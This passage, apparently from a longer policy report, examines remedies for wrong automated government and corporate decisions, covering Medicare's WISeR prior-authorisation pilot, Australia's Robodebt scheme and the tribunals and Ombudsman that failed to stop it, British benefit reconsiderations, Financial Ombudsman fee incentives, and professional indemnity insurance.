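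The Texas figures look less alarming in context. EFF's complaint compares the final 84% approval rate with 92% in Medicare Advantage nationally. But Medicare Advantage insurers require approval for a much wider range of care, while CMS chose WISeR's services because it suspected waste. Traditional Medicare approved about 77% of requests under its older rules in 2024.

Hanson, in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, describes the letters that CMS sent to four of the six contractors between January and March. They dealt largely with delays:

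| Contractor | What CMS found | The contractor's written reply |
|---|---|---|
| Genzeon, New Jersey | 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days | Took "full responsibility" and said it had fixed most of the causes |
| Zyter, Arizona | No decision letters sent to doctors or patients | Blamed a late start and technical faults, which it said did not affect clinical review |
| Virtix Health, Washington | Blank or incomplete letters and questionable denial patterns | None in the released records |
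| Innovaccer, Ohio | Online portal still not working after an extension to 5 February | None in the released records |

CMS demanded a corrective plan from Innovaccer and threatened to withhold payment. In slides later published by the Ohio State Medical Association (2026), Innovaccer reported receiving 80 to 100 calls and messages every weekday, far more than it had expected. It said 70% of them were about the status of a request.

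A doctor whose contractor had no working portal could send requests through the regional contractor, but CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* warned that this might take longer than 72 hours. In April, the Washington State Hospital Association surveyed 16 hospitals and found that patients were waiting four to eight weeks for approval alone. Before the pilot, hospitals had completed the same procedures in about two weeks. The survey can't represent all six pilot states, because it covered only Washington, whose contractor was among those with the most serious problems.

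Delay can also harm patients whose requests are eventually approved, and who are therefore missing from the denial figures. *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) describes Bill Curry, a 65-year-old cattle farmer in Oklahoma. For several years he had driven two and a half hours each quarter for an injection to treat his back pain. In February his clinic told him he now needed approval, so he had to go home and return about a month later. The two trips took ten hours. He didn't go back when the clinic asked him to come a third time to fill in a form about how he felt.

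Doctors in Ohio told CMS that delays had harmed patients, according to EFF. The letters don't establish how individual patients fared or whether anyone lost care that Medicare should have covered, but they suggest that CMS can spot a late decision more easily than a wrong one. CMS later required a corrective plan from Virtix for missed 72-hour deadlines, according to the law firm Parker Poe in *CMS Enforcement Action Heightens Scrutiny of AI-Assisted Medicare Reviews* (2026). Virtix could meet those deadlines by giving its clinicians less time for each file.

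### The pilot in December 2026

Congress has so far left WISeR in place. In June, the House Appropriations Committee approved a spending bill that would have barred federal money for the pilot, but the bill stalled. On 16 July, the Senate voted 46–50 along party lines against taking up a resolution to repeal it (Olsen, 2026, *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*). Senator Ron Wyden, who proposed the resolution, was one of the four senators who had asked for GAO's decision.

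The pilot continues under a temporary spending law that expires on 11 December, Hanson reports, so opponents could try to end it in the next spending bill. Democrats take control of both chambers on 3 January. If Congress doesn't act, the pilot is due to run until the end of 2031, and CMS has said it may add more companies, regions and services.

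## Reconsideration and tribunals in welfare benefits

People who lose a welfare payment usually have to ask the agency to reconsider before anyone independent will review the case. If they then appeal, a tribunal can order the agency to pay, just as outside reviewers can order American health insurers to pay. But a tribunal can correct one person's case while the same mistake remains in thousands of others. In Australia, tribunal members repeatedly rejected one method of calculating debts, but the government kept using it for years.

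### From the agency to the court

Maria's case followed a common route, in which software prepares a decision, another official in the same agency reconsiders it, and a tribunal and then a court can review it.

An Australian tribunal member takes the place of the original official and decides the case afresh, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024). The member can use evidence the official did not have. A court normally decides only whether the decision was lawful, and sends the case back if it wasn't. Tribunal review of a social security decision is free, while some other kinds of case cost more than 1,000 Australian dollars to bring.

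| | Who bears the cost | Evidence | Effect on later cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| First decision | The claimant, if it is wrong | Data the agency holds | None, but the software treats similar cases the same way |
| Reconsideration | The agency pays its staff; the claimant waits | The file and anything the claimant adds | Usually none |
| Tribunal | The state pays for the hearing; the claimant waits, often without a lawyer | The file and fresh evidence | Usually none at the first level |
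| Court | Both sides need lawyers, and the loser may pay | Mainly the existing record | Binds the agency and tribunals |

A *precedent* is a ruling that later decision-makers must follow. In Britain, the First-tier Tribunal, which hears most benefit appeals, doesn't set precedents, but the Upper Tribunal above it does. Leaving First-tier rulings non-binding makes sense for most disputes, because a finding that one claimant's payslips are genuine doesn't help decide the next claim. It works badly when the First-tier Tribunal finds fault with a method the agency has used on everyone.

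### How averaging created debts

Robodebt was an Australian government scheme that ran from about July 2015 to November 2019 to recover benefits that people had supposedly received in error. According to *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), the judgment approving compensation for the scheme's victims, software took a person's income from tax records, spread it evenly over the period and compared the result with what the person had reported each fortnight.

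Suppose a student earns $1,300 a fortnight for ten fortnights, then loses her job and correctly reports no income for the other 16 while on benefits. (Dollar amounts in the Australian cases are Australian.) If the tax record shows only her annual total of $13,000, the software averages it to $500 a fortnight. Under a rule invented for this example, which cuts benefits by 50 cents for each dollar above $150, it calculates an overpayment of $175 a fortnight, or $2,800 over the 16 fortnights. A 10% "recovery fee" brings the debt to $3,080, although she owes nothing. Averaging gives the right answer for someone with steady pay, but people on benefits often have casual or part-time work.

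*Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* (Kyrou, 2024), written by the tribunal's then president, explains that officials had compared tax and benefit records before Robodebt. Under the old approach, a compliance officer examined the cases with the largest discrepancies and often asked the employer for details. Robodebt largely did away with the officer and instead sent people an income figure, leaving them to disprove it. If they didn't reply, or the department rejected their explanation, they had a debt. The department could then deduct money from their benefits, take their tax refunds or send in debt collectors.

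The student would therefore need payslips she might have thrown away, while the department had legal powers to get the same records from her employer. In 2016 Parliament removed a six-year limit on recovering such debts, so people could need even older records.

The government unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about $751 million from 381,000 of them. Government lawyers had advised in late 2014 that the law required the use of actual fortnightly income, and in February 2015 officials told two ministers that the plan would need new legislation. But the version that went to Cabinet did not mention averaging and said that no legislation was necessary.

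### The rulings that nobody published

People who challenged a debt could go to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. Its first-level hearings were private, the department normally did not attend, and the tribunal did not publish the rulings. Either side could then ask for a second hearing, which both had to attend. The tribunal usually published its decisions from these second hearings.

In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, decided one of the most important first-level cases. He asked the department to answer specific legal questions and invited it to the hearing. It sent a written reply that skipped two questions and did not address whether averaging was lawful. Carney ruled that averaged tax data could not prove a debt. He told the department to recalculate the debt from fortnightly pay records, which it had the power to obtain.

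The department's lawyers found no grounds to appeal, but the department did not tell the tribunal about the ruling in later cases. The official in charge of appeals told a public inquiry in 2023 that she had not read it. She said a branch of 400 people could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year (The New Daily, 2023). That is about 33 decisions per person, and the branch didn't need to read them all because it had a list summarising the rulings on this scheme. She had passed that list to the department's chief lawyer within weeks of Carney's decision.

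Kyrou reports the inquiry's count for 2016 to 2022, in which tribunal members questioned the use of averaging to establish a debt in 431 first-level decisions and accepted it in the circumstances of the case in about 114. Carney gave a lower figure, 220 rulings against Robodebt, in an interview with the University of Sydney (2023). The count of 431 includes decisions in which members doubted the department's calculation without declaring the method unlawful.

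The department never sought a second hearing to challenge these decisions. It cited the disagreement among tribunal members as a reason to keep averaging. But the members couldn't easily resolve their disagreement because they didn't know about each other's rulings. Claimants hadn't seen the rulings either, so they couldn't cite them.

Losing individual cases cost the department very little. The average debt was about $4,100, so cancelling 431 average debts would have cost it about $1.8 million, or 0.2% of the total it collected. Challenging one of those decisions could have put the whole scheme at risk. In May 2018, a department lawyer advised against a challenge because it would put averaging "squarely into the public arena".

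Even if each of the 431 rulings concerned a different person with a Robodebt, they covered only about one in 1,000 of the people affected. The rest depended on the department to apply the rulings' reasoning to them. The correct rulings did not change the system that produced the mistakes, just as Meta kept restoring the police cartoon without fixing the system that removed it.

### What the inquiry found and what victims have received

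The government appointed a Royal Commission, a public inquiry with power to compel evidence, in August 2022. A summary of its findings, released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, describes "dishonesty and collusion" to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis. The inquiry also criticised the bodies that should have stopped the scheme, including the tribunal and the Commonwealth Ombudsman, whom officials had misled. It found that the department running the scheme had carried out tribunal rulings "only as far as was convenient", and that withholding them from other tribunal members breached the government's duty to litigate fairly.

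In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission (2026) found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct and that the other four people referred to it had not.

Claimants had to bring a class action, filed in November 2019, to win compensation. A 2021 settlement provided about $112 million. The inquiry then uncovered thousands of documents that the claimants' lawyers had not seen, which supported a new claim that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was. The government agreed to pay another $475 million in compensation, plus up to $73.5 million for legal and administrative costs. Beach approved the deal on 23 June 2026.

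People who repaid an unlawful debt can choose a fixed payment of $1,750 without proving further loss. Those who repaid nothing, or who turned out to owe at least as much as they had paid, can get $1,000 if they show the debt harmed them. Anyone with larger losses can ask for an individual assessment, with a limit of $50,000 for psychiatric injury. Some relatives of people whose deaths were linked to a Robodebt can also claim.

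About 125,000 people registered, according to The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026). That is equivalent to 29% of those wrongly pursued. One objector told the court that many victims were vulnerable and would not realise they had to register, because the 2021 settlement had not required it. Leftover money goes back to the government.

According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, updated in October 2026, fixed payments are expected between October 2026 and March 2027. Individually assessed payments should start in mid-2028, more than eleven years after Carney's ruling. The budget package that introduced robodebt was supposed to save $1.7 billion, but The New Daily puts the scheme's total cost to the government above $2.4 billion.

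### Britain's 80% measure for reconsiderations

British claimants usually have to go through *mandatory reconsideration*, a second look by the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), before they can appeal to a tribunal. In 2017 the department disclosed that one of its performance measures was for staff to uphold 80% of the original decisions. In the year to March 2017 they upheld 87.5%.

MPs on the Work and Pensions Committee called this figure a target and had heard evidence that reconsiderations "rubber stamp" the first decision, according to Disability Rights UK's *Victory for claimants as Government agrees to reform PIP & ESA process*. A minister denied that it had ever been a target. She said the figure helped the department find areas where first decisions might be poor, and that the department had stopped using it because of the confusion, according to Parallel Parliament's *Social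 Security Benefits* (2018).

The measure could have worked as the minister described. If staff in one office upheld only 60% of decisions, managers would have good reason to examine how that office made its decisions. But like the accuracy rate at the US Board of Veterans' Appeals, the measure could also reward staff for leaving mistakes alone. If 30 of every 100 challenged decisions were wrong, staff who corrected them all would uphold only 70% and fall short of the measure.

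Dropping the measure has not stopped the DWP from giving way late. The Department for Work and Pensions publishes these figures for Personal Independence Payment (PIP), a benefit for people with disabilities or long-term illness:

| | First decisions | Reviews of existing awards |
|---|---|---|
| Reconsiderations that led to an appeal | 34% | 37% |
| Appeals the DWP conceded before the hearing | 19% | 45% |
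| All decisions that a tribunal hearing overturned | 3% | 1% |

For every 1,000 completed reconsiderations of award reviews, about 370 people appealed, and the DWP conceded about 167 of those appeals after already looking at each case twice. New evidence may explain some of these concessions, but the DWP did not look again at the cases of claimants who did not appeal.

The 3% and 1% look reassuring because they count everyone who received a decision, including people who never appealed. The Ministry of Justice reports that claimants won 60% of benefit appeals of all kinds that reached a hearing from April to June 2026, or about 12,000 people. As with other overturn rates, none of these figures is the department's error rate.

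Delay also hurts claimants. In January 2026 the median PIP reconsideration took 79 days, according to Parallel Parliament's *Personal Independence Payment*. The advice site Benefits and Work reported that from January to March tribunal appeals were taking about eight months and well over 100,000 people were waiting. If Maria faced both delays, she would go without her 600 euros a month for more than ten months. In the following quarter the tribunal received 55% more appeals than a year earlier but completed only 9% more, so the wait may get longer.

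### Paying while the appeal continues

An agency could reduce the harm to people waiting for an appeal by continuing to pay them until it ends. In 2025, Britain's tax authority instead stopped child benefit for families who seemed to have left the country, using travel records that could include a departure but omit the return. Parents who had come home from a holiday then had to prove that they still lived in Britain. After complaints, the authority apologised, restored a check against payroll records and promised parents a month to reply before it stopped their payments.

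If the agency keeps paying benefits during appeals, some money goes to people who turn out not to be entitled to it. Suppose 100 people like Maria appeal, each appeal takes ten months, and 60 people win. Paying all 100 costs 600,000 euros, but the agency owes 360,000 of that anyway. The other 240,000 goes to the 40 who lose, and if the agency recovers half of it, it loses 120,000. If it pays nobody during the appeals, the 60 who win go ten months without money they were owed.

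These figures would change if continued payment encouraged more people with weak cases to appeal. Another 100 appeals with a 20% success rate would mean paying 480,000 euros more to people who then lose. Each of those 80 people would owe the agency 6,000 euros, which could harm them more than losing the benefit at the start. A faster tribunal would reduce both problems, and an agency that had to keep paying would have more reason to send its file promptly.

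The case for pausing a disputed decision is easier to make when the agency is demanding money back. Waiting ten months to collect a $4,100 debt costs the agency about $170 at 5% interest. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) recommended that staff not begin or continue recovery while someone disputes a debt, unless the law expressly allows it. The Australian Government's *Government Response* accepted this, but promised further changes only "within the underpinning legal framework".

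### Test cases

A tribunal that can bind later decision-makers can correct a faulty method with one suitable case. Australia replaced its tribunal in October 2024, and the new one has a panel for cases that raise wider issues. The panel has two or three members, including the president or a deputy. Other tribunal members must normally take the panel's decisions into account in similar cases, though those decisions are less strictly binding than a court ruling. The tribunal must publish decisions that have significant legal conclusions or policy implications. It can also compel an agency to attend.

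Kyrou argues that with these powers the tribunal would have acted on Robodebt by March 2017. That is plausible, but someone would still have had to notice the pattern, and the president would have had to choose to refer a case. Kyrou concedes that the department could have avoided a ruling by settling with the claimant, but he argues that the president could meanwhile have alerted ministers and a separate council that examines problems in government decision-making.

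Binding rulings can also spread a mistake. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority treated many parents as fraudsters and demanded back a whole year's benefit over small errors or missing payments. Parents appealed, but the highest court for such cases, part of the Council of State, accepted this all-or-nothing reading of the law for years, and lower courts largely followed it. The court changed course in October 2019, and in 2021 its judges published a review admitting they had kept to the strict reading for too long.

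A ruling for one Australian claimant could leave others no better off, whereas Dutch parents lost partly because earlier parents had lost. About one in five of the Australian rulings that took a position on averaging accepted it, so an early test case there could also have been decided wrongly. A test case therefore needs a well-represented claimant, a full hearing and a route to a higher court.

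### A duty to appeal or comply

The judge who approved the first Robodebt settlement in 2021 said the government could have avoided much of the hardship by heeding the tribunal's decisions or appealing against them. The department instead accepted each loss and carried on, which a legal duty to heed or appeal would have ruled out.

But an agency can't obey two contradictory rulings, and tribunal members sometimes get the law wrong. Australia's dispute over *income apportionment* shows why an agency needs the option of going to court. For years before December 2020, officials spread people's wages across more than one fortnight when calculating benefits. Legal Aid NSW's *Statement on calculating social security debts* (2026) describes the practice as unauthorised and the source of many unlawful debts. The remaining question was how to recalculate those debts.

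In August 2024 the tribunal cast doubt on the department's method of recalculation, and in October the department announced that it would follow its own interpretation. This resembled Robodebt, except that the ruling was public, the case went to court, and the Department of Social Services reports that it paused the affected debt work until the Federal Court ruled in July 2025. The Federal Court accepted the department's interpretation and, according to Lye, the department's secretary, the High Court unanimously did the same in June 2026. If the department had been obliged to comply with the tribunal at once, it might have recalculated many debts in a way that the courts later rejected.

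When the state appeals, the claimant also faces a longer dispute over what may be a small debt. Robodebt officials cited concern for claimants as a reason for not appealing, but the Royal Commission thought one was "entitled to be cynical" about that explanation. The state could address the valid part of this concern by paying claimants' legal costs and letting them keep the benefit of the original decision whatever the higher court decides. It could also suspend the disputed method in other cases until the court rules.

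### Reopening the cases of people who never appealed

A right of appeal does not help people whose time to appeal has run out. From 2013 to 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS that could find a claimant guilty of fraud without human review. It sent questions to online accounts that many people no longer checked and treated a failure to reply as grounds for a fraud finding. Some people learned of the finding only when the state began taking their money, after the deadline to appeal had passed. The agency later re-examined the fully automated findings and reversed most of them.

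Reopening cases works best when the agency can identify everyone affected from its own records, as it can when software has applied one faulty rule. It is harder when officials must judge each claim again. Britain's Upper Tribunal ruled in April 2016 on how to assess PIP claimants who need support to deal with other people, and the Supreme Court ruled on the issue in July 2019. The Department for Work and Pensions published *PIP administrative exercise for MM* (2026), the final report on its review of affected cases, in May 2026, ten years after the tribunal's decision.

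An agency can save work by making people apply, but many of those affected won't apply. Income apportionment may have affected up to three million people, according to Victoria Legal Aid's *High Court decision provides important clarity for up to three million people* (2026). The government offers up to $600 for each eligible debt, but people must apply, normally by 29 January 2027 (Department of Social Services fact sheet, 2026). The payment doesn't cancel the debt, which the government may start collecting again.

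The median affected debt was $330 and the average age of the debts was 19 years, according to the Department of Social Services' *Income apportionment Full Court of the Federal Court decision*. Recalculating a debt could easily cost more than the debt is worth, and few people still have payslips from that long ago. The government could cancel all debts this small and old without asking anyone to apply. It would lose some money that people owe, but neither side would need to find the records.

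## Ombudsmen and what they can order

An ombudsman can investigate a whole system, while a tribunal usually hears one person's appeal. The Commonwealth Ombudsman began investigating Robodebt in January 2017, two months before Carney's ruling. In a report that April, the ombudsman called the debts accurate given the information the department had. The government kept using averaging for more than two and a half years after the report.

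### Two kinds of ombudsman

A public-sector ombudsman investigates how government bodies treat people and recommends what they should do. An industry ombudsman settles disputes between companies and their customers, and may have the power to bind the company. If a customer accepts a final decision from Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service, which covers banks, insurers and lenders, the firm must comply. A customer who rejects the decision can still go to court.

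| | Commonwealth Ombudsman | Financial Ombudsman Service |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Free; can also start an investigation without a complaint | Free; customers normally complain to the firm first |
| Evidence | Can question witnesses, enter offices and search agencies' records | Can require both sides to supply information |
| Funding | Public money | A levy on firms and a fee for each case |
| Remedy | Recommendations | Compensation and other orders that bind the firm |
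| Follow-up | Can report an agency's inaction to Parliament | The customer can enforce an award in court |

Suppose a bank's fraud software wrongly flags a man's wages as stolen money and closes his account. The Financial Ombudsman Service could order the bank to compensate him and correct its records. The order would settle only his complaint, so the bank could keep using the same software on other customers unless its regulator intervened. The Commonwealth Ombudsman could investigate how a similar fault in a benefits system had affected everyone involved, but it could only recommend a remedy.

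### What the Ombudsman examined

Complaints and inquiries about Centrelink, the Australian government's benefits service, reached 1,563 in January 2017, up 87% from the previous July. Glenn (2017), the acting Ombudsman, reported the results of his investigation in *Centrelink’s automated debt raising and recovery system*. He examined the accuracy of the debts and how the department explained them and helped people respond, but not the policy behind the system.

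He criticised the first letters for leaving out the compliance team's phone number, and the website for not making clear that the software would average people's income. He also found that some people who had moved house first heard of their debt from a collection agency. During the investigation, the department began sending letters by registered post and accepting bank statements in place of payslips. It also stopped adding the 10% recovery fee automatically for people who responded.

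Glenn was satisfied that the debts were correct "based on the information which is available" to the department when it made the decision. But the main problem was that annual income alone could not show whether someone had been overpaid. In five of Glenn's own case studies, debts totalling $16,211 fell by 93%, to $1,210, after the department reassessed them. People who complain to an ombudsman aren't typical, but these cases show that a debt could be correct on the information available and still be far too high.

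About 20% of cases ended without a debt after the person gave an explanation, and critics had also claimed that this was the system's error rate. Glenn was right that it is not an error rate. He was reassured that the share was similar under the old manual process, but the figure leaves out people who owed nothing and never replied, and the department no longer checked with their employers. In a 2015 pilot, only 40% of people contacted the department after the first letter.

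The department told Glenn it had never estimated how many debts were too high or too low. He suggested testing a sizeable sample, including debts of people who had not responded, which could have exposed the problem. But he formally recommended only a "comprehensive evaluation" and "further consideration" of the risk of recovering too much, and the department could accept both recommendations without deciding any case again.

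### Guidance on automated decisions

Glenn drew on an Australian government guide from 2007, which says automated decisions should be lawful, fair, rational, transparent and efficient. It also covers whether software leaves officials free to use the judgement the law gives them. The recovery fee was a good test of this, because the law waived it for anyone with a reasonable excuse. The software asked people whether "personal factors" had affected their ability to report their income, but it asked before telling them they had a debt. Someone who thought she had reported everything correctly would naturally answer no. An official who opened her file might see that she had declared the income and the office had failed to record it.

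Glenn recognised this problem but wrote that only the courts could say whether the safeguards were legally sufficient. Guidance can help an ombudsman identify the right legal question, but it doesn't give him the authority to settle it. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme later recommended that agencies explain their automated systems in plain language and make the underlying rules available to independent experts. It also asked the government to consider giving a public body the power to audit such systems. With access to the rules, outside lawyers could have examined averaging without waiting for someone to appeal.

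### What the departments told the investigators

Two departments dealt with the Ombudsman. Human Services ran Robodebt, and Social Services was responsible for the policy and the law behind it. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) traces their emails almost hour by hour.

On 30 January 2017 the Ombudsman's office sent Human Services an outline of its report. Agencies often see drafts so they can correct factual errors. One official told colleagues that they had "a great opportunity to effectively co-write the report", since the investigators were short of time and could copy and paste the department's wording. Another said the aim of the next meeting was to reduce the Ombudsman's concerns and "take out problem areas", particularly the sections on accuracy and fairness.

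On 19 February the investigators asked Social Services for any legal advice it had received about averaging. The department had the 2014 advice from its own lawyers against averaging. It also had advice from January 2017, when an official had asked, after the investigation began, whether averaging was lawful as a "last resort". The lawyer said yes, but only as general advice, without knowing which income data the department was using or for what period.

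Both the lawyer and her manager thought the Ombudsman's request covered the 2014 advice. The department nevertheless sent only the 2017 advice.

The investigators then noticed that the 2015 ministerial briefing on the need for new legislation mentioned advice from Social Services. They asked for the advice, and Social Services sent it on 1 March with an explanation. According to an early draft of the explanation, it was "unclear" whether Social Services had misunderstood the plan or Human Services had changed it. According to the final version, Human Services had listened to the concerns and adjusted the process, so no new law was necessary. The Royal Commission found that Human Services had made no such adjustment.

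The National Anti-Corruption Commission found two people corrupt. One was the senior official who approved both replies, who it found had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It did not refer her to prosecutors because key admissions could not be used as evidence in a criminal trial. It cleared another official who had worked on the explanation, which relied on what colleagues had told her staff.

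The Senate Legal and Constitutional Affairs Legislation Committee's *Introduction and key issues* explains that the Ombudsman's office could have issued formal notices, with penalties for withholding documents. Instead, the office relied on trust and made requests that carried no penalty.

### How the report protected the scheme

By 1 March the investigators had the 2014 advice, accompanied by a false explanation. Glenn still published his report in April without a finding on whether averaging was lawful. The Canberra Times' *Doubts over robodebt lawfulness should have been obvious* reports that the Royal Commission criticised him for taking none of the available steps to settle the question, and said he should have kept a passage on legality from a draft.

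Human Services had paused the system in January to improve it, and resumed it after the report came out. The Royal Commission concluded that the investigation "did more harm than good". In its view, the report gave Robodebt a "veneer of legitimacy" and helped the scheme's defenders fend off advocacy groups, journalists and political opponents.

The department agreed to carry out all eight of Glenn's recommendations, and two years later the Commonwealth Ombudsman (2019) found "significant progress". But an agency can follow recommendations well and still continue to act unlawfully. Glenn had recommended, for example, that letters warn people that averaged debts "may be less accurate". A clearer letter would help someone who still had her payslips, but it could not make averaging a lawful way to prove a debt.

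The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *AIAL OCI Speech and Paper*, prepared for a law conference in July 2017, described a shift in how Human Services established facts and in the quality of information it would accept. When the department heard about the conference, a senior official suggested calling the Ombudsman to argue that "further negativity" would not help anyone.

Glenn had reason to be careful, because an ombudsman is not a court and a mistaken legal finding could have stopped a lawful programme. But he could have been careful without leaving readers with the impression that the debts were sound. He could have written that he had not determined whether averaging was lawful and that Social Services' own lawyers had once advised against it. If legal confidentiality prevented him from mentioning the advice, he could still have said that the question was open.

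### Powers added after Robodebt

Australia has since strengthened the Ombudsman's powers. Officials are now legally required to use their best endeavours to assist the Ombudsman, and the Ombudsman Act, as published by the Federal Register of Legislation (2025), lets the Ombudsman search agencies' records remotely. The Royal Commission also recommended that agencies' legal divisions oversee their responses and that the Ombudsman keep a log of communications with them. The government told the National Anti-Corruption Commission in February 2026 that it had implemented these reforms.

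With remote access, someone has to decide which records are relevant, which was also a problem in 2017. In its explanatory notes to the bill, the government expected agencies to restrict access to the material that mattered to an investigation. The Ombudsman told the Senate Legal and Constitutional Affairs Legislation Committee that relevance was for his office to decide. In *Inquiry into Oversight Legislation Amendment Bill 2024*, the Commonwealth Ombudsman added that agencies should not "deliberately" read requests narrowly to conceal information, which is very close to what Social Services had done.

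With these powers, investigators might have found the instructions behind the 2014 advice and learned that the department's explanation was false. But they already had the advice itself, and having search powers does not require an ombudsman to publish a conclusion about what he finds.

### The Dutch childcare report

In August 2017 the Dutch National Ombudsman published a report on the childcare benefits scandal. It concerned 232 families whose benefits the tax authority had stopped while it investigated suspected fraud at a childminding agency. The Ombudsman called the approach disproportionately harsh and recommended that the authority apologise to the parents and compensate them.

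The parents got compensation only after a government-appointed committee also recommended it in November 2019. The scandal eventually involved tens of thousands of parents and led the Dutch government to resign in January 2021.

The two investigations failed for different reasons. Australian officials accepted every recommendation, but no recommendation required the department to stop averaging, so a power to enforce them would only have produced better letters sooner. The Dutch Ombudsman asked for the right remedy but could not make the authority provide it. Binding powers might have spared those 232 families a wait of more than two years, although other parents would still have needed someone to apply the findings to their cases.

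### What a complaint costs a bank

The Financial Ombudsman Service expects 199,000 new complaints in the year to March 2027, down from about 210,000 the year before and nearly 306,000 the year before that, according to A&O Shearman's *UK FOS final plans and budget for 2026/27* (2026). The service attributes the decline to fewer complaints about commission on car loans and fewer from professional representatives, such as claims companies, but it expects more about credit cards and consumer credit. These totals don't separate automated decisions from others, so we can't tell from them whether banks' automated decisions are improving. The service plans to resolve 266,500 cases, 67,500 more than it expects to receive, which should shorten its queue.

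Firms fund the Financial Ombudsman Service. Since April 2026 it has charged them £680 a case, on top of a levy that raises £86 million. It waives the first £2,000 in case fees, which covers nearly three cases. When a customer complains without a professional representative, the firm pays the same fee whether it wins or loses.

Suppose a customer wants £300 from a bank, and the bank thinks she has a 20% chance of winning. If it lets the case go to the ombudsman, it expects to pay £680 plus 20% of £300, or £740. Paying her the full £300 at the start is cheaper, even though the bank expects to be right four times out of five. If the claim is worth W and the customer's chance of winning is p, paying in full is cheaper whenever

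W < 680/(1 − p)

Contesting a claim costs the bank £680, so it saves money by paying any smaller claim, even if it is certain it would win. If the customer has a 20% chance of winning, the bank saves money on average by paying any claim below £850.

Firms object that this makes them pay people with weak cases and encourages claims companies to send in more of them. A bank may also refuse to settle a small claim because it fears thousands of copies. The service now charges representatives as well, partly to encourage better evidence, as it explained in the Financial Ombudsman Service's *Plans and Budget 2025/26*. For a case brought by a representative, the charges are:

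| | Firm pays | Representative pays | Service receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer wins | £680 | £80 | £760 |
| Firm wins | £500 | £260 | £760 |

If a representative is involved and the bank has a 20% chance of losing, its expected fee falls to £536. The bank would then save money by paying claims below £670, so the change reduces the incentive to settle but does not remove it.

The last column gives a good reason not to go further and charge firms only when they lose. The service now receives the same amount whichever side wins. If only losing firms paid, it would earn more by ruling against them, just as Medicare's contractors earn more by refusing treatment.

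The fee also gives a bank a reason to prevent mistakes, but only if customers complain. Suppose its fraud software wrongly closes 10,000 accounts and 100 of those customers go to the ombudsman. The fees come to at most £68,000, or £6.80 for each wrongly closed account, which may be less than it would cost to have someone review each closure. If the bank settles early with those 100 customers, it avoids the fees, and the other 9,900 may never learn that they had a good case.

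### Whether an ombudsman should bind the government

Civil Liberties Australia, a campaign group, told the Senate committee that the post-Robodebt reforms were piecemeal because the Ombudsman still could not adjudicate complaints. It argued that an ombudsman without that power depends on the agency being willing to change its mind. Matthew Groves, a law professor, replied that the reforms made sense alongside others, including a new tribunal that can make binding decisions.

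The main argument against binding powers is that they could make agencies more defensive. Officials may discuss a problem openly when the ombudsman can only make recommendations, but will call a lawyer when they expect an order. The agency would also want a hearing and a right of appeal, and the ombudsman would begin to resemble a court, with similar costs and delays. Robodebt weakens the claim about openness, since officials withheld advice from an ombudsman who had no binding powers, but it doesn't show that they would have been more candid with one who had them.

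The Financial Ombudsman Service shows that binding decisions can work without making customers pay or hire a lawyer. But it mostly decides what one firm owes one customer. An order to stop a national debt programme would affect hundreds of thousands of people and a large part of the budget. If the ombudsman had misunderstood the law, the government would need a way to challenge the order.

Governments could let an ombudsman order modest compensation for delay or bad treatment, and send disputes about whether a system is lawful to a tribunal or court. Australia's Ombudsman can already recommend that the head of an agency refer a question to the tribunal. A stronger rule would require the agency either to accept the Ombudsman's finding or to refer the question within a fixed time. Under that rule, the Department of Social Services would have had to defend income averaging at a hearing in 2017,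 when the Ombudsman already had the department's 2014 legal advice.

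## Insurance and guarantees against wrong decisions

Insurers and guarantors promise in advance to pay if something goes wrong, whereas tribunals and ombudsmen decide afterwards who should pay. An advance promise can get money to people harmed by a wrong decision, but it can also give the deployer reasons to delay a correction or take less care.

### From the application to the claim

Suppose the vendor that runs the software for Maria's agency applies for *professional indemnity* insurance, which Americans call errors and omissions insurance, in case someone sues over its mistakes. During *underwriting*, the insurer asks what the software does, who uses it and what has gone wrong before, then decides whether to offer cover and at what price. The insurer might charge 20,000 euros a year to cover up to 1 million euros per claim, after the vendor has paid the first 10,000 euros, called the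 *deductible*, or *excess* in Britain.

If the agency later demands compensation for false matches, the vendor must tell the insurer promptly. The insurer can take over the defence, choose the lawyers and negotiate a settlement. The vendor pays the excess, and the insurer pays the rest up to the limit.

Whether the vendor's insurance pays depends largely on who brings the claim. Under the British insurer Hiscox's standard wording, *Professional indemnity for technology companies* (2021), the vendor would generally be covered if the agency sued over a software error. It probably wouldn't be covered if Maria sued, because the wording excludes most claims about software errors or personal data unless a client brings them. The wording also excludes fines and the cost of correcting the software, which would probably include fixing a bad matching rule.

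Hiscox also treats claims with the same cause as a single claim. This matters for software because one fault can cause the same error for many clients. Suppose 500 clients each claim 8,000 euros over the same fault. If these were separate claims, each would fall below the 10,000-euro excess and the insurer would pay nothing. As a single claim for 4 million euros, the insurer would pay its full limit of 1 million and the vendor would have to pay the other 3 million.

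### Who still has a reason to prevent mistakes

A company may take less care when someone else bears the loss, which economists call *moral hazard*. A vendor whose insurer pays for every error has no financial reason to look for errors, just as a reviewer whose agency shields him from all blame may never override the system.

An excess leaves part of the loss with the vendor. *Experience rating* does the same by basing the next premium partly on the vendor's own record. Leaving aside the insurer's costs and profit, a simple version is

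next premium = (1 − z) × average loss of similar firms + z × own insured loss

where z is the weight that the insurer gives to the vendor's record. If z is 0.25, every extra euro of insured loss adds 25 cents to the next premium.

Suppose the vendor could spend 30,000 euros on checks that would prevent a 100,000-euro claim:

| Insurance | Vendor saves by preventing the claim | Left after paying for the checks |
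|---|---|---|
| None | 100,000 | 70,000 |
| Full cover, fixed premium | 0 | −30,000 |
| 10,000 excess, fixed premium | 10,000 | −20,000 |
| 10,000 excess, z = 0.25 | 32,500 | 2,500 |

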